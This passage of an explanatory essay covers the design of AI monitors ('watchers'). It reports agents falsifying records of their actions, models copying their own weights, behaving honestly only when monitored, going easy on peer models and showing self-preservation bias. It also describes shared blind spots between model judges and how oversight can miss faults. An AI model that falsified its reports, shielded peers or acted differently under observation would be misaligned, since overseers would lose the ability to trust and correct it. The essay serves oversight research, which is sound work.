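Among other improvements, OpenAI plans to increase monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down before they act. The incident gives this plan some support. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, in which they openly discussed what they were doing. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. If a developer punished models for incriminating thoughts, they might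 write down fewer of them but misbehave just as often.

### Which remedies reduce shared error

Watchers from different model families are less likely to make the same mistakes, but their errors are still correlated. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. If two watchers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are correlated as strongly as those judges' errors, both miss a fault 5.8% of the time if they come from the same family and 4.1% if they come from different ones, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a clear difference between families on one dataset, but concluded that neither family nor prompt style accounts for the shared errors in general. The advantage of mixing families may also shrink if models' mistakes keep converging as they improve.

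Training judges separately from the same model does less to make their errors independent than using different models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared two judges trained from the same model in the same way but with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. *SynthAVE* reports that a new prompt also adds little compared with a judge from a new model family.

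Further training may also change the form a bias takes instead of removing it. The replication of the peer experiments followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The total rate of protective misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. But the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving honestly only when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer that tested only for copying would have concluded that the training had worked. This is one small model, but the shift is unwelcome in a watcher, because it would behave honestly whenever people checked on it.

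A simpler remedy for leniency is to withhold the information that causes it. The models in the peer experiments knew the consequences of a low score and how the peer had treated them. A watcher could receive the plan without its author's name, the history or the consequences, and someone else could decide what to do with the report. Models protected unfriendly peers less, which suggests that removing the history would help somewhat. The remedy might not work when a model judges its own output, because the results of *Self-Attribution Bias* suggest that models partly recognise their own work. A capable watcher might also guess what its report is for.

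Developers can test for partiality by changing one fact and keeping the rest the same. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with 23 models and 1,000 invented software upgrades. Each model had to decide whether a new system should replace an old one, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new. A model whose verdict depends on its role is partial, whatever reasons it gives. The power company could test a watcher the same way, by telling it in one run that the central AI wrote the plan and in another that an engineer did.

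Testers can measure shared blind spots by planting known faults and counting how many both watchers miss. If each watcher misses 10% of the faults, both would miss about 1% if their errors were independent, so a much higher rate is evidence of shared blind spots. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend checking each judge-model pair against known answers, since a judge that is fair to one model may overrate another.

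Human spot checks don't rely on a model's judgement. If 1% of the plans that the watchers approve are faulty, people who thoroughly check 100 approved plans at random have a 63% chance of finding at least one faulty plan, and checking 300 raises the chance to 95%. People are useful even if they make more mistakes than the models, as long as they make different ones. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which different models' answers were much more alike than different people's.

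But people have relationships to protect too. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, but it writes that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions about content and wording. It stands by its conclusions. The 63% and 95% figures also hold only if people recognise a fault when they see one. Engineers at the power company could spot-check a watcher's reports on ordinary repairs, but where they can't follow the central AI's plan, they could judge a random sample no better than the whole.
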